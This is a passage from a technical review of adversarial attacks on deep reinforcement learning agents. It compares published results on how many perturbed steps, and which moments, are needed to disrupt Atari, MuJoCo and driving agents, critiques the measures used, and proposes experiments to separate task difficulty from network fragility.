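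Their attackers transferred poorly between games, as one would expect. A network trained on Pong may learn to strike when the ball nears the paddle, which doesn't help in a game without a ball. An attacker who learns by trial and error doesn't have to write a new measure of danger for each game, but does have to train again for each one.

### Learning when to jam a sensor

An attacker can also learn timing without careful perturbations. In *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) disrupted the inputs of DQN and A3C agents that moved a robot arm, collected bananas or drove a small car in simulation. The attacks set the observation to zero, smoothed the sensor readings or used the gradient-sign method with a large ε of 0.3. The results are averaged over all three types of noise.

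One of their attackers needs only the states, the victim's actions and the rewards. It uses an evolutionary method, which tries many random settings of the attacker's parameters and moves towards those that work best. The other attacker reads the victim's Q-values and compares a weighted version of the preference gap with a fixed threshold. The weights change at every step, gradually decreasing for actions with high Q-values.

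| Task and victim | No attack | Random steps | Lin and colleagues' rule | Evolutionary attacker | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Robot arm, A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Bananas, A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Car, DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Car, A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

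The evolutionary attacker did about as well as the preference rule without access to the victim's weights, which suggests that trial and error can replace that access. The evidence for good timing is weaker than it looks in the table, because Yang and colleagues limited the random attack to 40 jams per episode but don't report how many the other attacks made. If the others made more, part of their lead comes from the extra jamming.

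The evolutionary attacker may also have been trained on the wrong reward. Yang and colleagues define its reward as the negative of the absolute value of the victim's reward. The banana collector earns +1 for a yellow banana and −1 for a blue one, so the attacker would receive −1 in either case. It would learn to stop the agent from collecting any bananas, even though steering the agent towards blue ones would do more harm.

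The weighted rule did best in all six tests, but it doesn't learn from the results of its strikes, since its weights depend only on the Q-values. For d actions and T steps, a running total based on the weighted Q-values is guaranteed to stay within √(2T log d) of the total for the best single action. This guarantee doesn't cover whether the attacker jams the sensor at moments that reduce the victim's return.

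### When there is nothing to wait for

In some systems, an attacker trained by trial and error learns to strike immediately. Haroon and colleagues' learned attacker blocks control signals instead of altering observations, and like Yu and colleagues' attacker, it is penalized for each attack. On a simulated pendulum and on a cart balancing a pole, it began blocking at the first tick of every episode and continued without a break. Against a standard controller, it caused a crash after an average of about 23 blocked ticks on the pendulum and 22 on the cart. A fixed-length attack from the first tick had to last 30 ticks to cause a crash in at least 95% of episodes on each system. This comparison doesn't show that the learned attacker needed fewer ticks, because its figures are averages and some episodes took more.

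On the quadrotor, however, a fixed block of 80 ticks still left 9% of episodes without a crash, whereas the learned attacker needed only about 19 ticks on average. It again usually started jamming almost at once, so its advantage probably came from adjusting the later jams to the quadrotor's movements. It still caused a crash in every episode when it saw only positions, and also when the noise in its observations was larger than the quadrotor's initial displacement.

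### Linking perturbations instead of choosing steps

The Advantage-based Temporal Attack, which He and colleagues published in 2026, perturbs every step, so it does not learn when to strike. "Temporal" refers to how it designs each perturbation. A Transformer takes the recent states, actions and perturbations over several stretches of time, the shortest five steps long, and produces the next perturbation to fit that history. Its training discourages large perturbations, so some may be very small, but nothing limits how many observations it alters.

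It also learns from recordings instead of its own trial and error. For each recorded perturbation, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better that perturbation is for the attacker than is typical in the same state. It then favours those with high estimates. This lets it combine good moments from different recordings, but the recordings must contain some successful attacks. In Seaquest, the DQN victim scored 2,385 without an attack. Attackers trained on recordings of strong and medium attacks cut this to 360 and 367, respectively. When the attacker was trained on recordings of random attacks, which had removed less than half of the reward, the victim still scored 2,326.

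In Breakout, the attack reduced four victims' scores to between 6 and 8 points, far below their scores under the timed attacks by Kos and Song and by Lin and colleagues. This comparison shows little about timing, because the attack also altered more observations than the timed attacks. The attack also did far more damage than the gradient-sign method applied at every step, which is another sign that the usual uniform attack is a weak benchmark.

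The results further weaken the argument that attacking fewer steps saves effort. After training, the Transformer needed 1.56 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong. It can therefore perturb every step of a game in less than half the time that Lin and colleagues' attack would need to perturb a quarter of those steps.

The method of He and colleagues could still be useful for timing. During an attack, one of its networks predicts the highest advantage available in the current state. The method uses this prediction only to guide the perturbations. An attacker with a limited number of strikes could perturb only when the prediction is high, though the prediction would need to account for the strikes left.

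## How few perturbed steps are enough to ruin an episode?

Published answers range from one perturbed step to a quarter of the steps in an episode. The numbers are hard to compare because researchers counted different things, allowed different amounts of change at each step and set different standards for success. The table lists the main results, with pixel limits on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study | Victim and task | Unit of count | Perturbed steps | Limit on each perturbation | What counted as success |
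|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, 2017 | DQN and A3C, five Atari games | Share of an episode | 25% on average | 0.007 per pixel | Reward as low as under the uniform attack |
| Kos and Song, 2017 | A3C, Pong | Frames per game | About 120 | 0.001 per pixel | No target; far more damage than striking every tenth frame |
| Qu and colleagues, 2019 | DQN, Breakout | Frames per game | 6 of 535 | One pixel, any brightness | No target; score fell from 224 to 13.7 |
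| Sun and colleagues, 2020, Critical Point Attack | A3C, Pong and Breakout | Steps per missed ball | 2 | None | The paddle misses |
| Same attack | DDPG, TORCS | Steps per drive | 1 | None | Crash or loss of control |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020, Antagonist Attack | A3C, Pong and Breakout | Steps per life | 3 | None | The agent breaks down |
| Same attack | PPO, four MuJoCo robots | Steps per episode | 1 to 5 | None | Large drop in reward |
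| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | DQN, four Atari games | Share of an episode | 3.9% in Pong, 10.3–17.9% elsewhere | 0.01 per pixel, newest frame only | No target; lost every point in Pong and 72–97% of the score elsewhere |

Lin et al. and Sun et al. looked for the smallest number of perturbed steps that reached a target. The other rows give the number of steps an attack perturbed at one setting and the damage it did. All these numbers are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better attack might need fewer steps. For example, Yu et al.'s attacker did more damage with fewer strikes when it was trained for longer.

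### Points, lives and whole games

Each ball the agent misses in Pong gives the opponent one point, and the game ends when one side has 21. The Critical Point Attack needs two perturbed steps per missed ball, so an attacker using it must perturb at least 42 steps to make the agent lose 21–0.

Sun and colleagues' figures for the preference rule, six steps and 9.0%, imply that a point lasts about 67 steps, so two steps are about 3.0% of a point. This is close to the 3.9% of steps that Yu and colleagues' learned attacker perturbed over whole games. The results look further apart than they are because one is a count of steps and the other is a percentage.

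The comparison is rough because the agents and their inputs differed. Yu and colleagues put a whole game at about 2,499 steps, and their victim won by an average of 18.4 points. A game with that margin has about 24 points, so each point would last about 106 steps. Attacking 3.9% of steps would then mean about 4.1 strikes per point, compared with about 2.6 if a point lasts 67 steps. The attack could also change how long a point lasts.

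The same conversion works for Breakout, where the player has five lives. Sun and colleagues' figures imply about 111 steps per life, and dividing the 535 frames that Qu and colleagues report by five gives 107. The close match supports the idea that Sun and colleagues counted a single life as an episode.

The next table puts the attacks on a common scale. It assumes that the agent loses every point or life, and that points and lives last equally long under each of Sun and colleagues' attacks.

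| Game and attack | Strikes per point or life | Strikes per game | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, Critical Point Attack | 2 | 42 | 3.0% |
| Pong, Yu and colleagues' learned attacker | 2.6–4.1 | 55–87 | 3.9% |
| Pong, Antagonist Attack | 3 | 63 | 4.5% |
| Pong, preference rule as run by Sun and colleagues | 6 | 126 | 9.0% |
| Breakout, Qu and colleagues' one-pixel attack | 1.2 | 6 | 1.1% |
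| Breakout, Critical Point Attack | 2 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Breakout, Antagonist Attack | 3 | 15 | 2.7% |
| Breakout, preference rule as run by Sun and colleagues | 5 | 25 | 4.5% |

Kos and Song's 120 perturbed frames are also on this scale. A Pong game has at least 21 points, so they perturbed at most about six frames per point on average.

The one-pixel attack needed fewer strikes per life than Sun and colleagues' planning attack, but not necessarily because its strikes were better timed. The two attacks had different victims. The planning attack targeted an A3C agent that could still reach the ball after one wrong move, while the one-pixel attack targeted a DQN agent, which may have moved into place later and so had less time to correct a mistake.

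The conversion also makes the planning attack look less impressive on Atari. Sun and colleagues compare their one or two steps with the 25% in Lin and colleagues' paper and write that both figures concern "the same applications", but the two papers share only one task, Pong. On the same Atari agents, planning cut the number of steps by a factor of three or less compared with the preference rule. The large improvement, from 80 steps to one, was in TORCS.

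Steps also differ in duration. Sun and colleagues put a MuJoCo step at about 4 milliseconds and conclude that five strikes can break an agent "within 20ms". That is the total time under attack. The Antagonist Attack can spread its strikes across the episode, so the time from first strike to last may be much longer. An Atari agent that repeats each action for four frames makes a decision about every 67 milliseconds, so two strikes in Pong last about 133 milliseconds, more than six times as long as the five strikes on the MuJoCo agent.

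An attack can also compute far fewer perturbations than it applies. One variant of Kos and Song's attack computed new perturbations on 10% of the frames and reused old ones on the rest. It altered every frame, so its attack rate is 100%.

### How many wrong actions, and how many strikes for each?

An attacker needs to cause a certain number of wrong actions to make the agent fail, and may have to perturb several steps to cause each one. The number of wrong actions needed depends on the task and on how well the agent recovers. The number of perturbed steps per wrong action depends mostly on the network and on how much the attacker is allowed to change.

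Because Sun and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation, their counts of perturbed steps should be close to the number of wrong actions needed to ruin an episode. But an attacker with no limit could in principle replace the whole observation with one from a different moment in the game, and even a network that ignored all small changes would respond to that.

With a tighter limit, some strikes fail. Suppose a miss in Pong takes two wrong moves in a row and each strike has an independent 70% chance of working. Both strikes then work 49% of the time. An attacker who makes the second strike even when the first fails would use about four strikes per lost point, twice as many as if strikes never failed. If each strike worked only half the time, the average would be eight.

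Yu and colleagues' attacks on Riverraid with a substitute agent suggest that if the perturbations are weak enough, no number of strikes will ruin an episode. Qu and colleagues found that changing more pixels in each frame generally did more damage, and so did perturbing more frames. An attacker can therefore often use fewer strikes by making each perturbation larger, or smaller perturbations by striking more often, so a count of strikes is incomplete without a limit on perturbation size.

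Choosing which wrong action the agent takes can also reduce the number of strikes needed. Pong has three moves with different effects, so an agent that needs to go up can go wrong by staying still or by going down. An attack that only pushes it away from "up", and leads to either mistake with equal probability, makes it go down twice in a row only a quarter of the time. Sun and colleagues' planning attack can target two downward moves. Yu and colleagues' perturbations did not target a particular action, so their attacker had to find moments when whatever action resulted was bad enough.

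### One altered frame in four inputs

Many Atari agents receive the last four frames at each step so that the input shows which way objects are moving. Each frame therefore appears in four consecutive inputs.

An attacker who edits the complete input just before it reaches the network directly affects one decision, because the game builds the next input from clean frames. If the attacker instead tampers with the camera or screen, each altered frame also appears in the next three inputs. Six altered frames could then affect up to 24 decisions instead of six, or 4.5% of a 535-step episode instead of 1.1%.

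The leftover perturbation may do little, because the attacker designed it for the newest frame and the network may treat older frames differently. It could also help the attacker, since old perturbations sometimes work on later frames. Qu et al. and Sun et al. both attacked agents with four-frame inputs, but neither measured this effect. Kos and Song's agent took one frame at a time as input, so an altered frame could not remain in its next input. To compare counts across these agents, researchers would need to report both how many times the attacker intervened and how many decisions used an altered input.

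### When one failure is enough

In TORCS, the attacker needs to cause only one crash. In Pong, the agent gets another chance after every point, so the attacker has to succeed 21 times. This difference explains much of why one strike is enough in TORCS while Pong takes 42.

The share of steps perturbed is more informative for tasks in which losses add up, and the number is more informative for tasks that one failure can end. If a Pong game went to 42 points instead of 21, the attacker would need twice as many strikes, but the share of steps would stay about the same. In TORCS, the number stays the same and the share changes with the length of the drive. One strike is 0.25% of a 400-step drive and 0.025% of a 4,000-step drive, though the car is no safer in the shorter one.

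A successful attack can also cut the episode short, which raises the percentage of steps attacked. If the drive in Sun and colleagues' TORCS example ended at step 67, three steps after the strike, one strike would be 1.5% of the steps actually driven, compared with 0.25% of the drive as planned. Researchers could avoid this problem by dividing the number of strikes by the length of an episode without an attack.

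Even the five strikes on HalfCheetah, which can recover from a stumble, are only 0.5% of a standard 1,000-step episode. A low share of perturbed steps can mean that the agent is easy to disrupt, that it cannot recover from one failure, or just that the episode is long.

### Strikes in one short burst

Most of these attackers can perturb the agent repeatedly, whenever a good moment comes. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) consider this often unrealistic because the attacker must be able to interfere at any time during the episode. They also object that many existing methods take too long to compute perturbations that do enough damage in a short burst.

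Krish and Rahmati's attack, SequΛ, is limited to perturbing a small number of consecutive steps. It borrows ideas from earlier methods for finding critical moments, but applies them within a single window. They tested it on MuJoCo robots with continuous observations and actions. They report that attacks within brief windows drastically reduced the agents' performance and did as much damage as attacks that could perturb steps far apart. They also found cases where attacking scattered key moments did not do enough damage.

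Requiring the perturbed steps to be consecutive leaves the attacker far fewer schedules to choose from. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick five steps in a 1,000-step episode, but only 996 of them are unbroken runs. Once the attacker has fixed the length of the run, they only have to decide when to start it.

An unbroken run of perturbed steps can never do better than the best possible schedule, because that run is itself a possible schedule. If SequΛ matches scattered attacks, either the best steps to attack on these robots are close together or the scattered attacks missed better schedules. Both explanations are plausible, and the first would fit Haroon and colleagues' pendulum tests, in which the learned attacker also attacked consecutive steps.

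The result may not hold for every task. In Yu and colleagues' three-step tree, the best two strikes have a gap between them. SequΛ's success suggests that such cases were rare or unimportant in the robot tasks, where the state changes gradually from one step to the next.

### Every second, fourth or sixth frame

An attacker can perturb frames on a fixed schedule instead of choosing critical moments. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks with Dreamer agents, which have memory. The attacker had access to the agents' weights and perturbed every second, fourth or sixth frame. For comparison, it also perturbed every frame, only the first half of the episode, or only the second half.

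Zhang and colleagues used five attacks. One changes the agent's action probabilities, another makes its actions more random, and a third lowers its estimate of future reward. The fourth corrupts its summary of the past, and the fifth makes that summary disagree with its predictions. They set the perturbation limit ε to 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest limit is about 31 grey levels, far more than in the Atari studies that capped how much each pixel could change.

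They measured robustness by the area under the curve of score against ε, scaled so that a perfect score at every ε gives 1. With these four values, the clean score counts for one sixth of the total. An attack that reduced the score to zero at every nonzero ε would still leave a robustness of about 0.16, so the measure makes attacks look weaker than they are.

The table gives results for two of the agents, R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-InfoNCE. The attack columns give the average over the five attacks, and the noise columns show the effect of random noise on the same frames.

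| Frames perturbed | Share | R2-Dreamer, attacks | R2-Dreamer, noise | Dreamer-InfoNCE, attacks | Dreamer-InfoNCE, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 100% | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| First half | 50% | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Second half | 50% | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
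| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The damage fell faster than the number of perturbed frames. Noise on every sixth frame probably did very little, so the score under that noise is a reasonable stand-in for an undisturbed agent's score. Relative to that baseline, perturbing every second frame did about half as much damage as perturbing every frame. Perturbing every fourth frame did only about 6% as much to R2-Dreamer and 11% as much to Dreamer-InfoNCE. The other two agents showed the same pattern under the attack on their internal predictions. That attack left all four agents with scores between 0.505 and 0.607 when it altered every frame, and between 0.925 and 0.959 when it altered every fourth frame.

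Perturbing an evenly spaced quarter of the frames achieved almost nothing here, although Lin and colleagues matched the uniform attack by perturbing a quarter of the steps on average. The agents and tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to timing. But Kos and Song also found that perturbing every tenth frame did little to their Pong agent, so evenly spaced attacks have done poorly against both a small agent from 2017 and much newer ones with memory.

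Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent clean frames correct the agent's summary of the past before the errors build up. Their results fit this explanation, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because three good moves after a wrong one may undo the damage. Running the same schedules on an agent without memory would help separate the two effects.

They also attribute the greater damage from first-half attacks to errors that persist in memory. Again, there is a simpler explanation in how episodes are scored. A late attack can't take away reward the agent has already earned, while an early one can leave the robot in a bad position for the rest of the episode. To test whether memory is responsible, an experimenter could stop the early attack, reset the agent's summary to what it would have been without the perturbations, and leave the robot where it was. Any improvement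 in the remaining score would come from repairing the memory.

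## Is an agent's fragility really concentrated in a few states?

An attack that needs only a few strikes doesn't by itself show that an agent has only a few weak points. If a wrong turn at any step of a drive would cause a crash, one strike would be enough, whenever the attacker made it. Comparing the same number of strikes at different moments gives better evidence. Yu and colleagues' Pong agent, for example, lost three points under random strikes and every point under well-chosen ones.

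Experiments without an attacker also suggest that in some tasks, including Pong, serious mistakes are concentrated in a few moments. The evidence is weaker for many other games. Very little evidence shows whether an agent's actions are easier to change at some moments than at others.

### Easy to change, costly or hard to undo

A "fragile" state can mean one where a small perturbation changes the agent's action, where the wrong action does serious harm, or where the agent can't undo the harm. A state can have one of these properties without the others. The table gives invented figures for a self-driving car at three moments.

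| Moment | Smallest perturbation that causes a wrong action | Loss without any correction | Share the car recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two similar routes | 0.001 | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Straight road | 0.003 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Corner | 0.010 | 100 | 10% | 90 |

The choice of route is the easiest decision to change, but changing it does the least damage. An attacker limited to perturbations of 0.005 can't cause a wrong turn at the corner, so the best target is the straight road, where an attack reduces the agent's return by 5. Doubling the limit to 0.010 lets the attacker cause the wrong turn and raises the loss from the best attack to 90.

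Q-values already account for recovery, so the loss V(s) − Q(s, a) matches the last column of the table. A better driver might recover 60% of the loss at the corner and lose only 40, so a state can be more critical for one agent than for another.

For an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, how easily its action changes is linked to how much expected return it loses from the change. In 2011, Amir-massoud Farahmand used the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state, to explain why agents often act well even when their Q-values are inaccurate. If the gap is large, moderate errors don't change which action has the highest Q-value.

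A perturbation has to overcome the same gap. If it can shift each Q-value estimate by at most e, it can only make the agent switch to an action whose estimate is within 2e of the best. If the original estimates were accurate, the easiest mistakes to cause would therefore reduce the agent's expected return the least. One strike would reduce it by at most 2e, and k strikes by at most 2ek.

In Pong, suppose the agent's network estimates that moving up just before the ball arrives is worth 1 and moving down is worth −1. To make the agent move down, a perturbation must shift at least one of these estimates by 1 or more. If a change too small to see can do this, the network is responding far too strongly to it. How small a perturbation can cause the mistake therefore depends on the network, while the game determines how much the mistake hurts the agent's score.

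### Replacing decisions with a default action

If only a few decisions matter, a crude rule should be able to make the others. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, tested this on trained agents by replacing some of their decisions with a default action, which in the main experiments was to repeat the previous action.

They first ranked the states by importance. They ran 1,000 episodes of each Atari game, each time using the default action in a random selection of states, and marked each episode as a success or failure depending on its score. A state ranked high if using the default action there was associated with failure. They adapted this method from software debugging, where it helps find the lines of code responsible for a bug. To keep the number of Atari states manageable, they shrank each screen to 18 × 14 pixels with nine levels of brightness and treated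 screens that then looked identical as the same state.

They then let the agent make its own decisions only in the highest-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. The table shows how much control the agent needed to keep 90% of its usual performance. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole.

| Task | Share of states | Share of steps | Share of steps, states ranked at random | Share of steps, random actions as the default |
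|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 69% | 61% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 98% | Not reported |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% | 96% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% | 95% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 93% | 100% | 95% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Riverraid | 95% | 99% | 100% | Never reached 90% |

The Pong agent kept 90% of its performance while repeating its previous action at 58% of steps, and the CartPole agent did the same at 78% of steps. Repeating actions in randomly chosen states worked much worse, so some decisions in these tasks matter more than others.

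The results also depend on whether researchers count states or steps. In Demon Attack, the agent needed control in only 20% of states, but it visited them so often that they made up 98% of its steps. An attack budget limits the number of steps, so the 98% figure is more relevant, and it gives little sign that fragility is concentrated.

Most of the games resembled Demon Attack more than Pong. The agent needed control at fewer than 60% of steps to reach 90% of its usual performance in only four of the 23 Atari games in the main experiments (Krull, Pong, Breakout and James Bond). In another 13, it needed control at between 84% and 99% of steps. In the remaining six, it never reached 90%, but these games are weak evidence about concentration because the default took over whenever the agent entered a state missing from the ranking. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were missing.

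The choice of default action also makes a large difference in some games. When Pouget and colleagues used random actions instead, the share of steps that needed the agent's control rose from 42% to 96% in Pong, and it also rose a lot in CartPole and Breakout. They say the choice doesn't affect their conclusions because the results changed little in most games, but these three games had all shown strong concentration with the original default.

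A likely reason is that repeating the previous action extends the agent's own decisions. If the agent moves the paddle up and the default then repeats "up" for three steps, the agent has in effect chosen all four moves. So the Pong result may show that the agent rarely needs to change direction, not that the direction it chooses is usually unimportant.

A decision may be a good one to attack even if a default action could safely replace it. On a straight road, a car can safely keep its previous steering angle, but a sharp left turn could send it into a barrier. Conversely, an agent may need control at 99% of steps because many small mistakes add up, even if no single mistake is serious.

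A state's importance also depends on what the agent does in other states. Letting the agent make its own decision in one more state sometimes made it perform worse, because that decision led it into other states where it still followed the default. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' three-step tree, the harm from the strike at step 0 depends on a later strike.

### Charging an agent for taking control

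Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, trained new agents to decide when taking control was worthwhile. At each step, the agent either chooses an action and receives a penalty η, or lets a default policy act without penalty. In most of the experiments, the default policy chose actions at random.

The best strategy is to take control only when the lazy-gap is larger than η. The lazy-gap is

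G(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the default policy's actions,

where Q includes the penalties the agent will pay later.

The lazy-gap measures how much value the agent loses by taking an average action, whereas the value gap measures the loss from the worst action. Suppose a state has four actions with Q-values of 1, 1, 1 and 0. With a random default, the lazy-gap is 0.25 and the action gap is 0, but the value gap is 1. If the Q-values are 1, 0, 0 and 0 instead, the lazy-gap rises to 0.75 and the action gap to 1, while the value gap stays at 1. An attacker who can induce any action could make the agent lose 1 in either state, but a random action would usually do no harm in the first state and lose 1 in the second.

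These measures picked out different states in a small maze where the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The lazy-gap was high where the agent picked up the key, passed through a doorway or reached the treasure. The action gap was about equally high along the agent's whole route, and the value gap was highest near the treasure. Whether importance looks concentrated therefore depends partly on which measure researchers use.

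The number of states that seem to matter also depends on the cutoff. When Jacq and colleagues raised the penalty for taking control in the maze from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent did so in fewer and fewer states, with no sharp boundary between those that mattered and those that didn't. At 0.05, it acted mainly near the goal and where it could move from one room to another.

The Atari results fit the idea that a few moments matter most. In Breakout, the agent took control shortly before it had to hit the ball. In Bowling, it took control while aiming and left the rest to chance, since its actions had no effect once the ball was rolling. Agents trained with different penalties were also compared with an ordinary DQN agent on six games that are hard to explore, averaging over three training runs. In Gravitar, an agent that took control at less than 10% of steps scored almost as much as DQN. In Private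 Eye, an agent that took control at 20% of steps scored more than DQN, and in Zaxxon, one that took control at less than 30% of steps reached 80% of DQN's score.

These comparisons favor the new agents. A score of 0% means no reward, so an agent's percentage includes any points that random play would have earned. Pouget and colleagues instead set 0% at the level of random play. DQN may also be a weak baseline in games that are hard to explore.

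An agent that is penalized for using control also has a reason to avoid places where it needs control. It might keep far enough from a cliff that random steps are safe, while an ordinary agent takes a shorter path along the edge and has to choose every step carefully. The experiment therefore shows that some games can be played well with few decisions, but not that an ordinarily trained agent plays them that way.

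### What random actions cost

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much mistakes reduce an agent's return. They define the true criticality of a step as the expected fall in return if the agent takes n random actions in a row from that step and then follows its policy again. To estimate it, they save the game at that step, let the agent play on normally, then return to the saved point many times and try different random actions.

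They tested agents trained with A3C and with APE-X, a method based on DQN, on Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. Because the simulations are too slow to run during play, they looked for a quick measure that could predict their results. For A3C, they used the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest action probabilities, a variation on Lin and colleagues' action preference gap. For APE-X, they used the value gap.

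They then used the quick measure to estimate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit. They set the margins to aim for 95% confidence that the expected loss would stay within that limit. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, 47% of losses happened in the 5% of steps with the smallest margins.

The losses are strongly concentrated, though 53% of them happened elsewhere. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. That would work only if a better action at those steps could save the agent, which the 47% figure doesn't establish. In some cases the agent may have made the decisive mistake earlier.

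Fragility was less concentrated when the disturbance lasted longer. A single random action in Beamrider had very little effect unless the log-probability difference was above 5, meaning the agent's most likely action was more than 148 times as likely as its least likely one. With 16 random actions in a row, the losses were noticeable even at a difference of 1, where the ratio is only 2.7. An agent that is vulnerable to a single mistake in only a few states may therefore be vulnerable to a run of mistakes in many.

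Even at the steps with the highest log-probability differences, up to four random actions often did no harm. The relationship between this difference and the harm done was even less regular in Pong. Although the A3C agent played almost perfectly there, averaging between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, its network's outputs seemed to understate the importance of some moments.

Testing with random actions also underestimates the damage an attacker could do. If one of four actions reduces the agent's return by 10 and the others don't affect it, a random action reduces the return by 2.5 on average, but an attacker who can induce the harmful action can cause the full reduction. A step that looks fairly safe under random actions may therefore be critical under attack.

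### How widespread are easy changes?

The experiments with default and random actions measure how harmful mistakes are, but not how small a perturbation could cause them. Kos and Song studied the perturbations using one A3C Pong agent. They altered its input in two directions, one along an attack perturbation and the other chosen at random, and coloured each point on a map by the action the agent chose there.

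The map was fragmented, so small changes to the input often changed the agent's action. Treating duplicate actions as the same didn't remove the fragmentation. Retraining the agent on random noise or attack perturbations didn't remove it either, and may even have made it worse.

All of these maps cover a single frame of Pong. They show that an agent's action can be easy to change at one moment, but not how many other moments are similar or how much reward the agent would have lost by acting differently in that frame.

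Some of the fragmentation may come from how Kos and Song drew the maps. An A3C agent chooses its actions at random according to their probabilities, so they sampled its action seven times at each point and plotted the most common one. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of moving up and a 40% chance of moving down everywhere on the map. About 29% of the points would still show "down", even though the network's output is the same at every point. Plotting the action the network rated most probable would have avoided this.

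Kos and Song's attack provides a better sign that an agent's actions are easy to change in many states. It worked just as well when it reused each perturbation for the next nine frames, so perturbations designed for one frame seem to have changed the agent's actions in many others.

Yu and colleagues' learned attackers also attacked at many steps where the preference gap was small or ordinary. This counts against the idea that vulnerable steps always have a large gap. But the attacks may still have depended on a small set of important steps that the gap doesn't identify.

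In Krish and Rahmati's tests on simulated robots, one short, unbroken attack did as much damage as scattered strikes. This result can also be interpreted in more than one way. The attack was concentrated in time, but the robots may be vulnerable to a sustained disturbance in many different states, as the Beamrider agent seemed to be. Starting the same short attack at random times would show how much the choice of window matters.

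### Separating the task from the network

Many moments that look critical are dangerous because of the task. An agent has little time to correct a mistake when a ball is about to pass its paddle or its car is near a corner. In Pouget and colleagues' CartPole experiments, the pole was usually upright, but decisions mattered most when it was close to falling.

They also compared a good CartPole agent with a weaker one from a training run they had stopped early. The two agents chose the same action in about 64% of states overall, but in 80% of the tenth of states that mattered most to the good agent. This suggests that the task strongly favours certain actions in those states and that agents learn them early. The comparison covers only one simple task, but its result is hard to explain if importance depends entirely on the quirks of a particular network.

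Results from different experiments also roughly match. The table compares how much control Pouget and colleagues' agents needed with the attack rates of Yu and colleagues' learned attackers.

| Game | Steps where the agent needed control | Steps the attacker perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 42% | 3.9% |
| Space Invaders | 93% | 10.3% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 13.5% |
| Riverraid | 99% | 17.9% |

Pong has the lowest figure in both columns and Riverraid the highest, even though the experiments used different agents. This may reflect differences between the games. The evidence is weak because it covers only four games and the attack rates depend on the penalty that Yu and colleagues set for each attack.

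To test whether the fragility comes from the task or the network, a researcher could force wrong actions without perturbing the observations. But replaying the actions from a successful attack would be uninformative for an agent without memory, because the same actions at the same steps, with the same random events, must lead to the same return. If the agent has memory, any difference in return would show how much harm the perturbations did by corrupting that memory.

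A more useful experiment would also cover steps where the attack failed or the attacker didn't strike. The researcher would save the game at a large random sample of steps and, at each one:

1. force every possible action in turn, then let the agent play on, to measure how much each mistake costs;
2. search for the smallest perturbation that makes the agent choose each of those actions;
3. repeat the forced mistakes, but let a much stronger agent take over afterwards.

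Suppose that, out of 1,000 sampled steps, an attacker can do serious damage at only 50. Perhaps the attacker can cause a mistake at any step, but only 50 of those mistakes are seriously harmful. Or perhaps a mistake would be seriously harmful at every step, but the attacker can cause one at only 50. An ordinary attack experiment would yield 50 good targets in both cases. Separately measuring how harmful a mistake is at each step and how large a perturbation is needed to cause it would show that the concentration comes from the task in the first case and from the network in the second.

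The stronger agent would help separate the difficulty of the task from the victim's poor recovery. If a mistake leads to a loss of 0.8 when the victim plays on but only 0.3 when the stronger agent takes over, at least 0.5 of the loss comes from the victim's failure to recover. The other 0.3 might be unavoidable, or an even better player might recover some of it.

Several studies have done parts of this experiment. Grushin and colleagues came closest to measuring how much damage mistakes do across ordinary play, but they used random actions and didn't check which ones a perturbation could induce. Sun and colleagues forced specific wrong turns in TORCS to check their predictions of crashes, but they didn't measure the perturbation each turn would need either. Lee and colleagues replaced the actions of StarCraft II teams directly and found that well-timed attacks did more damage than randomly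 timed ones, so timing can matter even when the attacker doesn't have to fool a network.

None of these studies measured both how much reward each mistake loses and the perturbation needed to cause it at the same steps. Grushin and colleagues' method would make this fairly practical in a simulator, because it doesn't require playing every game to the end. By their formula, with a discount factor of 0.99, following each trial for 299 steps keeps the expected error from stopping early below 5%, provided that the average difference in reward stays about the same over time. A researcher could then search for perturbations at the same saved steps.

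## Do methods that explain an agent's key decisions also tell an attacker where to strike?

Researchers who train and explain agents ranked decisions by importance before attackers did. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used the value gap to decide when one agent should advise another, four years before Lin and colleagues published their timing rule. Later methods learn a ranking from recorded games or by experimenting on the agent. Two papers that share three authors also use such rankings to attack agents. Both papers replace the agents' actions directly, so their results show how much harm wrong actions do at the chosen steps, but not whether an attacker could cause those actions by altering observations.

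### Spending advice instead of strikes

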